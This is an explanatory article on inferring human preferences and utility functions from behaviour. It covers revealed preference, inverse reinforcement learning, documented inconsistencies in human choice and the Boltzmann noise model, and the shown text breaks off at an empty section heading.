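# Inferring human preferences from behaviour: the limits of current methods and the search for a hidden utility function

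## What it means to infer preferences from choices

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists built a theory of it in the twentieth century to study consumers. In the late 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence took up a version of the problem, hoping that a machine could learn a task by watching someone perform it. Both fields usually produce a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a computer can then try to maximise that number. People choose too inconsistently for their choices alone to determine these numbers. Anyone who infers preferences must therefore also assume something about how people make mistakes, and much of the subject's difficulty comes from that assumption.

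Suppose someone tells a software assistant that they want to eat well, but every evening they buy a doughnut from a bakery on their walk home from work. The assistant has to interpret these purchases when it orders their groceries and plans their routes. The purchases fit two explanations. Perhaps the person likes doughnuts more than they care to admit and would be glad of a box in the next delivery, or perhaps they would be glad of a route that avoids the bakery.

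### Preferences, utility and choice

Economic theory starts from comparisons between pairs of outcomes. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define a preference relation as a ranking that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes x and y, the person finds x at least as good as y, y at least as good as x, or both. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A utility function u represents such a ranking by assigning each outcome a number, so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person finds x at least as good as y.

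According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice*, a ranking of a finite or countable set of outcomes can be represented by a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive. For a finite set, one such function assigns each outcome the number of outcomes that it equals or beats. If someone ranks fruit above a doughnut, and a doughnut above going home hungry, the utilities are 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 100, 2 and −7 would work equally well, because this kind of utility is ordinal, meaning that only the order matters. Uncountable sets need a further condition, and continuity (no sudden reversals of ranking as outcomes shift slightly) is sufficient. Without continuity, a utility function may not exist. For example, if health and taste both vary smoothly, a person for whom the slightest gain in health outweighs any amount of taste has a complete and transitive ranking that no utility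 function can represent.

Ordinal numbers don't help in deciding whether a risk is worth taking. For that, economists use the kind of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in 1944, which is based on preferences between lotteries and requires two more conditions. Continuity, as defined for lotteries, means that if a is better than b and b is better than c, some gamble between a and c is exactly as good as b. Independence means that when one prize in a lottery is replaced, a person prefers the new lottery exactly when they prefer the new prize. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that, with finitely many prizes, anyone whose preference relation meets both conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function v. The only functions that give the same ranking in this way are those of the form αv + β, with α positive. Suppose a person finds getting a doughnut for sure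 exactly as good as a 70% chance of fruit and a 30% chance of going hungry. If fruit is worth 1 and hunger 0, the doughnut is worth 0.7.

A preference is an attitude, but an observer sees only actions. Revealed preference connects the two. As *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes it, the economist infers a preference when a consumer takes one bundle of goods but could have afforded another. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed going further and defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. Economists have largely not adopted that definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).

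Choices from a finite set of outcomes fit some preference relation if and only if they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone would pick x from one menu that includes y, and y from another menu that includes x, they must be equally willing to pick x from the second menu. This condition is demanding, and people often break it. With three outcomes, there are 24 possible rules for picking one item from every menu, and Osborne and Rubinstein count only six that match a strict ranking.

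People can pass the test without choosing the option they like best. Some take the first option that is good enough, a habit economists call satisficing. Osborne and Rubinstein show that a satisficer who always meets the options in the same order passes the test perfectly. If the doughnut buyer does this, a utility function that ranks doughnuts above fruit will fit their choices, but only because they reach the bakery before the greengrocer on the way home.

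### The inverse problem

A ranking of single purchases leaves out their later effects, such as how a doughnut tonight affects tomorrow. Most work on machines that infer preferences therefore treats the person as acting in a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function R(s, a) that assigns a number to each action in each state. The utility of a course of events is the discounted sum of its rewards. Solving the process means finding a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every state (Arora and Doshi, 2021).

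Describing what someone wants as a sum of rewards assumes more about their preferences than describing it with a utility function. A University of Edinburgh lecture lists five conditions from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling and colleagues. The first four are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth, which concerns time, is roughly that putting the same step in front of two futures must shrink the difference in value between them by the fixed factor γ.

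*Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Stuart Russell with first posing the inverse problem, in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then gave it its classic statement. The observer knows everything about the decision process except the reward, and has to extract the reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". For a finite set of states, with rewards attached to states alone, they worked out exactly which reward functions qualify. Write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the action the person takes, and Pₐ for the matrix under some other action a. The person's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a, every entry of

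(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R

is at least zero. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists how much each state is worth to someone who keeps to the policy. The condition therefore amounts to this: from no state does a different action lead, on average, to somewhere better.

Many reward functions make the same observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because every policy is then optimal. Economists face the same problem, since a person indifferent between all outcomes could choose anything. Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among the candidates. They preferred rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero.

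### How the decision model changes the answer

Ng and Russell assume in their definition that the person acts optimally. This assumption is one example of a decision model, a rule that links someone's values to their actions, including their errors. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats the inverse problem as incomplete until someone specifies this rule, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this rule the behavioural model. The general task is to find a utility function that would produce the person's behaviour under a given decision model.

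A small version of the doughnut case shows how much the inferred preferences depend on the model. In this version, buying a doughnut brings a pleasure worth p but makes the next day sluggish, while walking past makes the next day a good one. A sluggish day is worse than a good one by c. With γ at 0.9, buying is worthwhile when p is at least 0.9c, or equivalently when c is at most about 1.11p. The observer sees a purchase every evening and wants to estimate c.

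| Decision model | What the purchases imply | What a helpful assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| The person chooses perfectly | c is at most 1.11p | Adds doughnuts to the order |
| The person counts everything after today at half its worth | c is at most 2.22p | Finds out more, and avoids the bakery if c is above 1.11p |
| The person does not know that doughnuts cause the bad days | Nothing about c | Tells them |
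| The person reliably picks the worse option | c is at least 1.11p | Avoids the bakery |

In the second row, c could be 2p. Tomorrow's discomfort from each doughnut would then count for 1.8p, against a pleasure of p. The person would still buy the doughnut, because the discomfort counts for only 0.9p at the moment of purchase.

*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes a hypothetical chooser like the one in the last row, who acts to minimise their own happiness. The choices are perfectly consistent, so a preference relation does describe them, but it is the exact reverse of what the person wants. Rubinstein and Salant therefore separate behavioural preferences, which summarise choices, from mental preferences, which bear on well-being. They also hold that different ways of choosing call for different "deduction rules" for inferring preferences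 from choices. An assistant trying to help needs to infer the mental preferences, and it cannot determine which row of the table applies from the evening receipts alone.

Further observations narrow the possibilities, but only with more assumptions. Suppose the person is asked a day ahead and turns down tomorrow's doughnut. Under the second model, both the pleasure and the discomfort lie in the future, so the bias towards today drops out and the refusal implies that c is at least 1.11p. Together with the evening purchases, this puts c between 1.11p and 2.22p. Under the first model, the two observations contradict each other unless the person is exactly indifferent between buying the doughnut and not buying it.

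A defender of the first model can explain apparent inconsistencies by redescribing the outcomes. Osborne and Rubinstein retell an example from Luce and Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant, who picks salmon over steak and then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs, both of which he detests. The longer menu is evidence of a good kitchen, which makes the steak a different dish, so his choices need not be inconsistent. Similarly, a warm doughnut at six o'clock might be a different thing from a doughnut on tomorrow's list. Such redescriptions are sometimes right, but an observer who allows them without limit can make any behaviour look consistent.

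The person also said that they want to eat well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to treat such a statement, either as one more piece of behaviour or as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. If the statement is treated as behaviour, the assistant needs a rule for inferring preferences from what people say, just as it needed one for their purchases. If it is treated as a report, it is evidence against the first row of the table, though people can also be wrong about themselves.

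### Why not simply copy the person?

An assistant could imitate a person's choices without inferring the preferences behind them. In behaviour cloning, a machine learns to take whatever action the person took in each state, so an assistant trained on someone who buys doughnuts will buy doughnuts too.

A machine that only copies an expert struggles in situations that the examples don't cover. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares copying with inferring preferences, using an expert's routes through a city. If a street closes, a machine that has learned what the driver cares about, such as short journeys and no tolls, can plan a new route, but one that has only memorised the turns cannot. Small copying errors also lead an imitator into situations that the expert never faced. Stanford University's *Imitation Learning* describes one remedy, which is to repeatedly ask the expert what they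 would have done in those situations.

Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They also wanted models of how humans and animals learn, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares their approach with a parallel tradition in economics.

The other reason to infer values is to do better than the person does, which also depends on the decision model. If the assistant assumes that the person chooses perfectly, it must conclude that no policy open to them beats the one they already follow. It can still help by offering something new, such as a faster route or a shop they had not heard of, but it cannot correct their mistakes because it assumes they make none.

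### Narrow and ambitious inference

The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) performs nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. It assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars. Two policies with the same discounted total of each feature then earn the same reward, whatever the weights are, so the algorithm can match the expert's totals without determining the weights. This guarantees performance close to the expert's only in the setting where the expert gave the demonstrations. The weights matter if the roads change or the aim is to improve on the expert.

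The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *ambitious vs narrow value learning*, contrasts this sort of aim with a much larger one. A narrow learner picks up the goals someone is pursuing at the moment, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday or fixing a bug without causing new ones. In the doughnut case it would learn the person's budget and delivery times, and perhaps that they dislike waste. An ambitious learner tries to capture what the person wants over the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow.

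Christiano sees the appeal of the ambitious version. A sufficiently clever machine will make plans far better than any human's, and correcting errors that people can easily recognise does not obviously prepare it to choose among such plans. Still, he thinks researchers have dismissed the narrow version too quickly. A narrow learner could learn that people want to stay in effective control of their AI systems and to understand better what they want. A machine that served those two wishes well could leave the hardest questions to people and help them think those questions through.

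The ambitious learner has to answer those questions itself. They include how to weigh one's own welfare against other people's, and which activities a person really wants to pursue as opposed to enjoying in the moment. The doughnut is a small example of the second. Christiano doubts that a single notion of "what I want" exists in many of these cases, because people often answer even simple questions about them inconsistently.

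## How human choices are inconsistent

The doughnut buyer who turns down tomorrow's doughnut and then buys tonight's shows one of several kinds of inconsistency that psychologists and economists have documented. In each case, no single ranking of the options could have produced all of the person's choices. Some of these patterns are easy to attribute to noise or changing needs, but others are much harder to explain that way.

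### Changing answers and cycles

The mildest kind of inconsistency is random variation, in which a person who faces the same pair of options repeatedly does not always pick the same one. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports an experiment in which people made ten choices between artworks, ten between brands and ten between gambles, repeating each choice 15 times. Participants with damage to a region at the front of the brain changed their answers from one repetition to the next, but every such patient's choices fitted a model in which preferences are transitive, as did those of most other participants. Researchers often treat such variation as error around fixed values, for instance by assuming Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks better options with exponentially higher probability.

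A more serious inconsistency is a cycle, in which someone prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. This breaks transitivity, so no utility function fits. But preferences that vary can look like a cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an invented example in which a student regularly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She always picks the place nearest to where she has been teaching, and she teaches in three different buildings, so her ranking is transitive on any given day but changes from day to day.

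The adviser fails a common test called weak stochastic transitivity. The test requires that if a person chooses x over y with probability at least one half, and y over z with probability at least one half, then they also choose x over z with probability at least one half. According to Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, some utility function ranks the options as the person's majority choices do if and only if those choices pass this test.

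Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a different test, the triangle inequality:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

Anyone who switches between transitive rankings satisfies this inequality, however often they use each one. The adviser satisfies it because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the maximum allowed. A second adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. He looks more consistent, but he violates the inequality because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. If he were switching between transitive rankings, his first two preferences would hold together at least 80% of the time, and each time they did, he would also prefer the alumni centre to the coffee shop. He would then pick the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time, but he does so only 70% of the time.

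The best-known evidence for real cycles is an experiment the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which the prize fell as the chance of winning rose. In a later version with updated prizes, they range from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, so a person might ignore that difference and take the bigger prize every time. The two extremes differ by 4/24, which is harder to ignore, so the same person might switch to the safer gamble. Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed prone to this pattern, and had them choose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times. He concluded that five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity.

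When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed his data, six of the eight students broke the triangle inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding two new sets of gambles. Each student made 818 choices. Only one of the 18 broke the inequality significantly, in two of the three sets. The researchers explain that people's preferences vary from one moment to another but are transitive at each moment. Their analysis assumes that a person draws a new ranking at every choice. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) compares this approach with a rival one.

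In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) use data from Tversky's experiment and four repetitions of it, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues, but reach a different conclusion. They fitted models in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, weighing the difference in prizes against the difference in chances. Of 116 people, 41 (35%) made choices that strongly supported a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity, and 27 (23%) made choices that strongly supported one that violates the triangle inequality. The 116 include 26 people whom the original researchers screened out and whose data do not survive. The shares are therefore higher among the people analysed, though the screening also selected for people likely to have cyclic preferences.

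They also used each person's choices in a separate part of the experiment to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. Of the 29 people they expected to violate it, 20 did, compared with only 5 of the other 31. This difference is hard to explain by noise alone. Changing needs could also explain it, since the adviser would fail this test repeatedly too. The violations of the triangle inequality are better evidence of real cycles, but in the data of Regenwetter and colleagues, the choices of only one person in 18 strongly supported a model with such cycles.

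Tversky chose his gambles to provoke cycles, so these figures don't show how common cycles are in ordinary life. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used other carefully designed lotteries and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on transitive preferences with random variation.

### Gambles, descriptions and prices

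People can have a complete and transitive ranking and still violate expected utility theory, which also requires independence. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the classic example in 1953. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version of it in 1979, with hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds. The example is easiest to follow as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 | Share choosing it |
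|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 | 18% |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 82% |
| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 17% |

Participants chose between two lotteries, A and B, and then between two others, C and D. Each lottery can be described as 100 equally likely tickets. In A and C, the first 33 tickets pay 2,500 and the 34th pays nothing. In B and D, the first 34 tickets each pay 2,400. The last 66 tickets pay 2,400 in both A and B, and nothing in both C and D. Because these 66 tickets pay the same within each pair, they should not affect either choice under the independence axiom. Anyone who maximises expected utility and picks B must therefore also pick D. If u(0) is 0, choosing B means that 0.34u(2,400) is greater than 0.33u(2,500), and choosing C means the opposite. Yet 61% of the participants chose both B and C.

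Framing effects violate an even more basic requirement, that describing the same outcomes differently should not change a person's choice. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group 72% chose the first. Another group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first.

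The preferences people express also depend on how they are asked. In a preference reversal, a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this in 1971 with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but then asked for more money to part with the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. A ranking of the bets inferred from these people's choices would therefore be the reverse of one inferred from their prices.

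### Menus and dates

If a person has a fixed ranking, adding an option to a menu cannot make them more likely to choose one that was already there. This is also true if their ranking varies, as long as the menu does not affect how it varies. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely tested this with a magazine's subscription offers. When 100 students could choose between an online subscription for $59 and a print-and-online one for $125, 32 chose the more expensive offer. Another 100 students were also offered print alone for $125. None of them chose it, but 84 chose print and online together. Later experiments have found that this sort of effect is fragile when people see pictures of the options or try them, rather than read a list of attributes.

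*Rational inference of relative preferences* drops the assumption that each option has a fixed value. In its theory, an option's desirability is always relative to the other options available. This can explain why people's choices change with the set of options, but a value learned from one set may not carry over to the next.

Preferences can also change as a date approaches. With a fixed discount factor like γ, which economists call exponential discounting, the passing of time alone never reverses a person's ranking of two dated rewards. With hyperbolic discounting, it can, because the first days of delay reduce a reward's value by a larger proportion than later days do. Suppose a reward of x is worth x/(1 + d) when it is d days away. A person then prefers 15 in 31 days (15/32, or about 0.47) to 10 in 30 days (10/31, or about 0.32). Thirty days later, the same person prefers the 10, which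 is now available immediately, to the 15, which is a day away and worth 15/2, or 7.5.

By the same formula, this person plans to wait for the 15 until the 10 is one day away and the 15 is two days away, when both are worth 5. A day later they take the 10. Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein looked for this pattern in 1995 by offering people a smaller, earlier reward or a larger, later one at various delays. As both rewards came closer, 34 of the 36 participants switched from the larger to the smaller. But in surveys where broad populations choose between sums of money, at least as many people show the opposite bias and are more patient about the present than about the future.

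### How economists measure consistency

Economists use the generalised axiom of revealed preference to test whether a whole set of purchases is consistent. The axiom counts indirect comparisons as well as direct ones. If a person bought x when they could have afforded y, and y when they could have afforded z, then x is revealed preferred to both y and z. The axiom requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then x cost at least as much as y when the person bought y. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom, some utility function exists that those purchases maximise. Conversely, if a person maximises a utility function and their wants are never completely satisfied, their purchases satisfy the axiom.

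Suppose a person spends $10 a day on fruit and doughnuts. On Monday fruit costs $1 and doughnuts cost $2, and they buy two pieces of fruit and four doughnuts. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and they buy four pieces of fruit and two doughnuts. Each day they could have bought the other day's bundle for $8, so each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, which violates the axiom.

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures the size of such failures. It is the largest fraction e for which the violations disappear when the economist shrinks every budget to e times its size before checking which bundles the person could have afforded. In the example it is 0.8, because $8 would be just enough to buy each bundle on the other day. A person with no violations scores 1.

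*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) measured this index for 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person made 25 decisions online, dividing points between two accounts at an exchange rate that varied from decision to decision. They knew that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so. The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the violations. Scores varied widely, with a median of 0.930 and a tenth percentile of 0.676, according to a presentation by Silverman (2015), one of the researchers. A rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, which suggests that the experiment measured something about how people make decisions elsewhere.

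A high score does not guarantee sensible choices. Choi and colleagues point out that a person who always puts every point in the first account, even when the other offers more points and is just as likely to pay, scores a perfect 1. This is because their choices maximise a utility function that counts only the first account. To detect such choices, the researchers added a copy of each person's choices with the two accounts swapped and recalculated the index. The average fell to 0.733.

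Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, object that the index does not test expected utility. The index accounts for inconsistent choices by changing how much a person has to spend, but expected utility restricts the rate at which they trade money in one outcome for money in another. Their alternative measures how far a person's beliefs would have to differ from the true odds for their choices to fit expected utility. The average in the Dutch data is 1.289, and a person with that score would have to treat an even chance as anything up to about 2.3 to 1.

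They applied both measures to 3,724 people from three experiments, including the Dutch one. On the efficiency index 795 people scored a perfect 1, but only five fitted expected utility exactly. An exact fit is a harsh standard, since a small slip of the mouse can spoil it, and a statistical test that allows for some error rejects expected utility only moderately often. The gap still matters for inferring a utility function from such choices, because a perfect efficiency score shows that some utility function fits a person's choices, but that function may be useless for predicting how they handle risk.

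### Explaining inconsistency away

Several of these inconsistencies disappear under a more detailed description, as the diner's switch from salmon to steak did. The adviser, for example, always chooses "the nearest place". In Allais's problem, a person who draws ticket 34 in gamble A gets nothing and also knows that they gave up a certain 2,400, which may well feel worse than getting nothing in gamble C. Choi and colleagues generalise this by adding a factor ω to the utility function, representing anything relevant that the experimenter does not observe, such as the time or the person's expectations. The person's choices satisfy the axiom if ω stays fixed, but can violate it if ω changes, even though the person maximises utility throughout.

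The mathematics doesn't limit how often ω may change. If it differs for every choice, Monday's fruit and Tuesday's fruit count as different goods. Nobody can buy Tuesday's fruit on Monday, so no purchase can conflict with any other, and everyone scores a perfect 1. Any behaviour, even choosing by coin toss, maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

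A utility function whose values can be filled in only after each choice predicts nothing. Its value for Tuesday's doughnut, for example, depends on whether the person buys it. It also treats every choice as correct, which leaves an assistant no mistakes to correct. A very permissive theory of errors also predicts nothing, because it can explain any choice. Echenique and colleagues note that their measure can fit any set of choices if it allows large enough deviations in beliefs, and that a general enough model of errors makes expected utility untestable.

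A useful utility function therefore has to treat some situations as the same even when the person behaves differently in them. Choosing those situations is partly a judgement about what people have reason to care about. Experiments on anchoring, the influence of a number that someone has just heard, illustrate this. In 2003 Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then asked each student for the most they would pay. For a box of Belgian chocolates, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered about $21 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $10.

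Almost everyone calls this a bias. Nobody seriously argues that people place a value on paying prices close to their social security number.

Suppose two shops sell the same chocolates, but the assistant in one is very rude. People would probably pay less there. This may also be a bias, since the chocolates taste the same, but it seems reasonable to care about how a shop treats its customers, so opinions will differ. In a third case, the service is identical, but one box is delicious and the other is disgusting. People will pay more for the delicious one, and no one would call that a bias, since taste is almost another word for preference.

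In all three cases, changing one detail changes the price. If the details had neutral labels, a list of the prices would not show which difference was a mistake, or whether the students had a true price in mind before they heard a number. People agree about many such cases, so the judgement is less arbitrary than it might sound. But they agree because they share a view of which details ought to affect the price of chocolate, and an economist who calls the first case bias and the third taste relies on that view.

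## Treating inconsistent choices as noise around a true utility function

An observer can avoid deciding case by case which choices were mistakes by assuming that the person has a true utility function and that their choices deviate from it at random. With enough choices, the deviations should cancel out. Earlier methods made the simpler assumption that the person makes no mistakes.

### When every choice is a constraint

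In 2001 Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Dirk Ormoneit published a method for learning a person's utilities from their past decisions. It represents the situation as a decision tree, which branches wherever the person makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and it assumes that the observer knows all the probabilities. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) compares it to Ng and Russell's approach because both turn behaviour into linear constraints. The expected utility of the branch the person chose must be at least as high as that of every branch they passed up.

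Suppose the doughnut buyer's bakery sometimes sells out, and anyone who arrives too late goes hungry. Let d be the utility of a doughnut and f the utility of fruit, which is always available. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and going hungry has utility 0. One evening there is a 70% chance that doughnuts are left, and the buyer goes to the bakery, so 0.7d ≥ f. Another evening the chance is 40%, and the buyer takes the fruit, so f ≥ 0.4d. Fruit is therefore worth between 40% and 70% as much as a doughnut.

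Many pairs of numbers still fit. Chajewska and colleagues choose among them with a prior, a probability distribution over what the observer believed beforehand about the person's utilities. They restrict the prior to the utility functions that satisfy the constraints and draw samples from what remains. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (2005), by Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, three students at Aalborg University, describes a related method that needs no prior. It picks the point at the centre of the largest ball that fits between the constraints. The paper also explains that when a decision has several stages, the observer rarely learns what the person would have done on branches they never reached. Both methods put upper and lower bounds on the value of those branches, which loosens the constraints.

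Now suppose there is an 80% chance that doughnuts are left, and the person takes the fruit anyway. This requires f ≥ 0.8d, but the first evening required f ≤ 0.7d. The only solution is that d and f are both 0, which makes a doughnut, fruit and going hungry equally good, so a single slip erases everything the observer had learned. Hansen and colleagues rule out this trivial solution by requiring the chosen option to be strictly better than the others, but then contradictory choices leave no solution.

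### Random deviations

Nielsen and Jensen (2004) drop the assumption of consistency in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, because they think it rarely holds in real decisions. They interpret inconsistent behaviour as random deviations from an underlying true utility function. In the bakery example, the observer can treat the contrary evening as some evidence that the person values fruit more highly, and weigh it against the other evenings.

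They propose one algorithm that learns from a batch of observations all at once and another that adapts as observations arrive, which suits people whose preferences change. Suppose someone buys a doughnut every evening until the end of June and fruit every evening after that. An observer who pools the whole year and assumes fixed preferences would conclude that the person is almost indifferent between the two, while one who adapts would conclude that the person used to prefer doughnuts and now prefers fruit.

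Adapting is also difficult, because a slip and a change of mind look the same at first. Hansen and colleagues distinguish drift, a gradual change in a person's behaviour, from fluctuation, a sudden change, and from noise, a single faulty observation. To decide whether to discount the older observations as outdated or the newest one as a slip, the observer has to assume something about how quickly preferences change.

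In Nielsen and Jensen's tests, both algorithms moved towards the true utility function even with very few observations. Measuring this requires knowing that function, which is possible for a simulated chooser but not for a person. Such a test can show that an algorithm recovers a utility function when one exists and the errors are of a kind it can handle, but not that people's inconsistencies are random deviations from such a function. Some inconsistencies may have regular causes that the observer left out, as when the adviser picked whichever meeting place was nearest.

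### The Boltzmann rule

To learn from noisy choices, an observer needs to say how likely each error is. The most common answer is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

The sum runs over all available options b. The number β, often called the rationality parameter, controls how closely choices follow utility. When β is 0, the person chooses completely at random, and as β grows, they pick the best option more reliably. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls this rule the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, and developers also use it to train language models on people's comparisons.

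With only two options, A and B, the rule simplifies to

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = β(U(A) − U(B))

Someone who picks A over B 73% of the time is about 2.7 times as likely to pick A as B, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. If β is 1, A's utility is therefore about 1 higher than B's.

| Utility gap when β is 1 | How often the person picks the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2.2 | 90% |
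| 5 | 99.3% |

Under this rule, people often make mistakes when the options are nearly equal, but very rarely when the difference is large.

The Boltzmann rule is a version of a choice rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Luce assumed that a person's relative chances of picking two options don't depend on which other options are available, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If every option has some chance of being picked, the condition implies that each can be given a positive weight so that the person picks it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Setting the weight of option a to exp(βU(a)) gives the Boltzmann rule.

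This condition often fails. Suppose someone picks a doughnut over an apple half the time, and the bakery then adds a second doughnut that differs only in the colour of its icing. The rule gives all three options equal weight, so it predicts that the person will pick the apple only a third of the time, though the new icing gives them no reason to eat fewer apples. Ariely's magazine offers are a real example. If we treat each group of 100 students as a single chooser with β equal to 1, the choices from the shorter menu imply that the print-and-online subscription is worth about 0.75 less than the online one, while those from the longer menu imply that it is worth about 1.66 more.

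One argument for using the rule anyway is that it adds few assumptions. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan suppose that an observer knows only that a person's average reward falls short of the best possible by some amount ε. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the observer selects the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, to avoid assuming anything else about how the person chooses. The result is the Boltzmann rule, with a higher β for a smaller ε. But this argument applies only when the observer knows nothing more, and an observer often does know more. Someone who knows that the errors mostly happen in the evening, for instance, should use a different distribution.

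*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* derives the Boltzmann rule from axioms under which a person also values having comparable options open. This added value equals the entropy of their choices divided by β. If A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and β is 1, always choosing A gives a total of 1. Choosing A 73% of the time gives the highest possible total, 1.31, of which 0.73 comes from the options and 0.58 from the entropy. The same choices therefore fit both a person who mistakenly chooses B 27% of the time and a person who likes variety and makes no mistakes.

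### Inferring rewards from a course of action

In a Markov decision process, an action's value includes later rewards. Researchers write Q(s, a) for the total discounted reward a person can expect if they take action a in state s and then act optimally. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, replaces U with Q in the Boltzmann rule. The observer starts with a prior over reward functions and gives more weight to those that make the observed actions more probable.

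Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, describe one way to do this when β is also unknown:

1. Draw a candidate reward function and a candidate β from their priors.
2. Work out Q for that reward function, and use the Boltzmann rule to find how probable the observed actions would be.
3. If the actions are more probable than under the current candidate, switch to the new one. If they are less probable, switch with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
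4. Repeat many times, recording the current candidate at each step.

The recorded candidates show which reward functions are plausible and how plausible each is. A contradictory action makes some of them less probable but doesn't rule any out. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also used their results to compute new policies, which scored higher than the demonstrator's policy on the demonstrator's own reward function.

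Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies the same idea to whole courses of action. For example, if actions have predictable results, the probability that a driver takes a particular route is proportional to the exponential of the route's total reward. Like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the method matches the expert's feature totals. Many ways of behaving can produce the same totals, and Ziebart's method selects the one with the highest entropy.

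### Which errors average out

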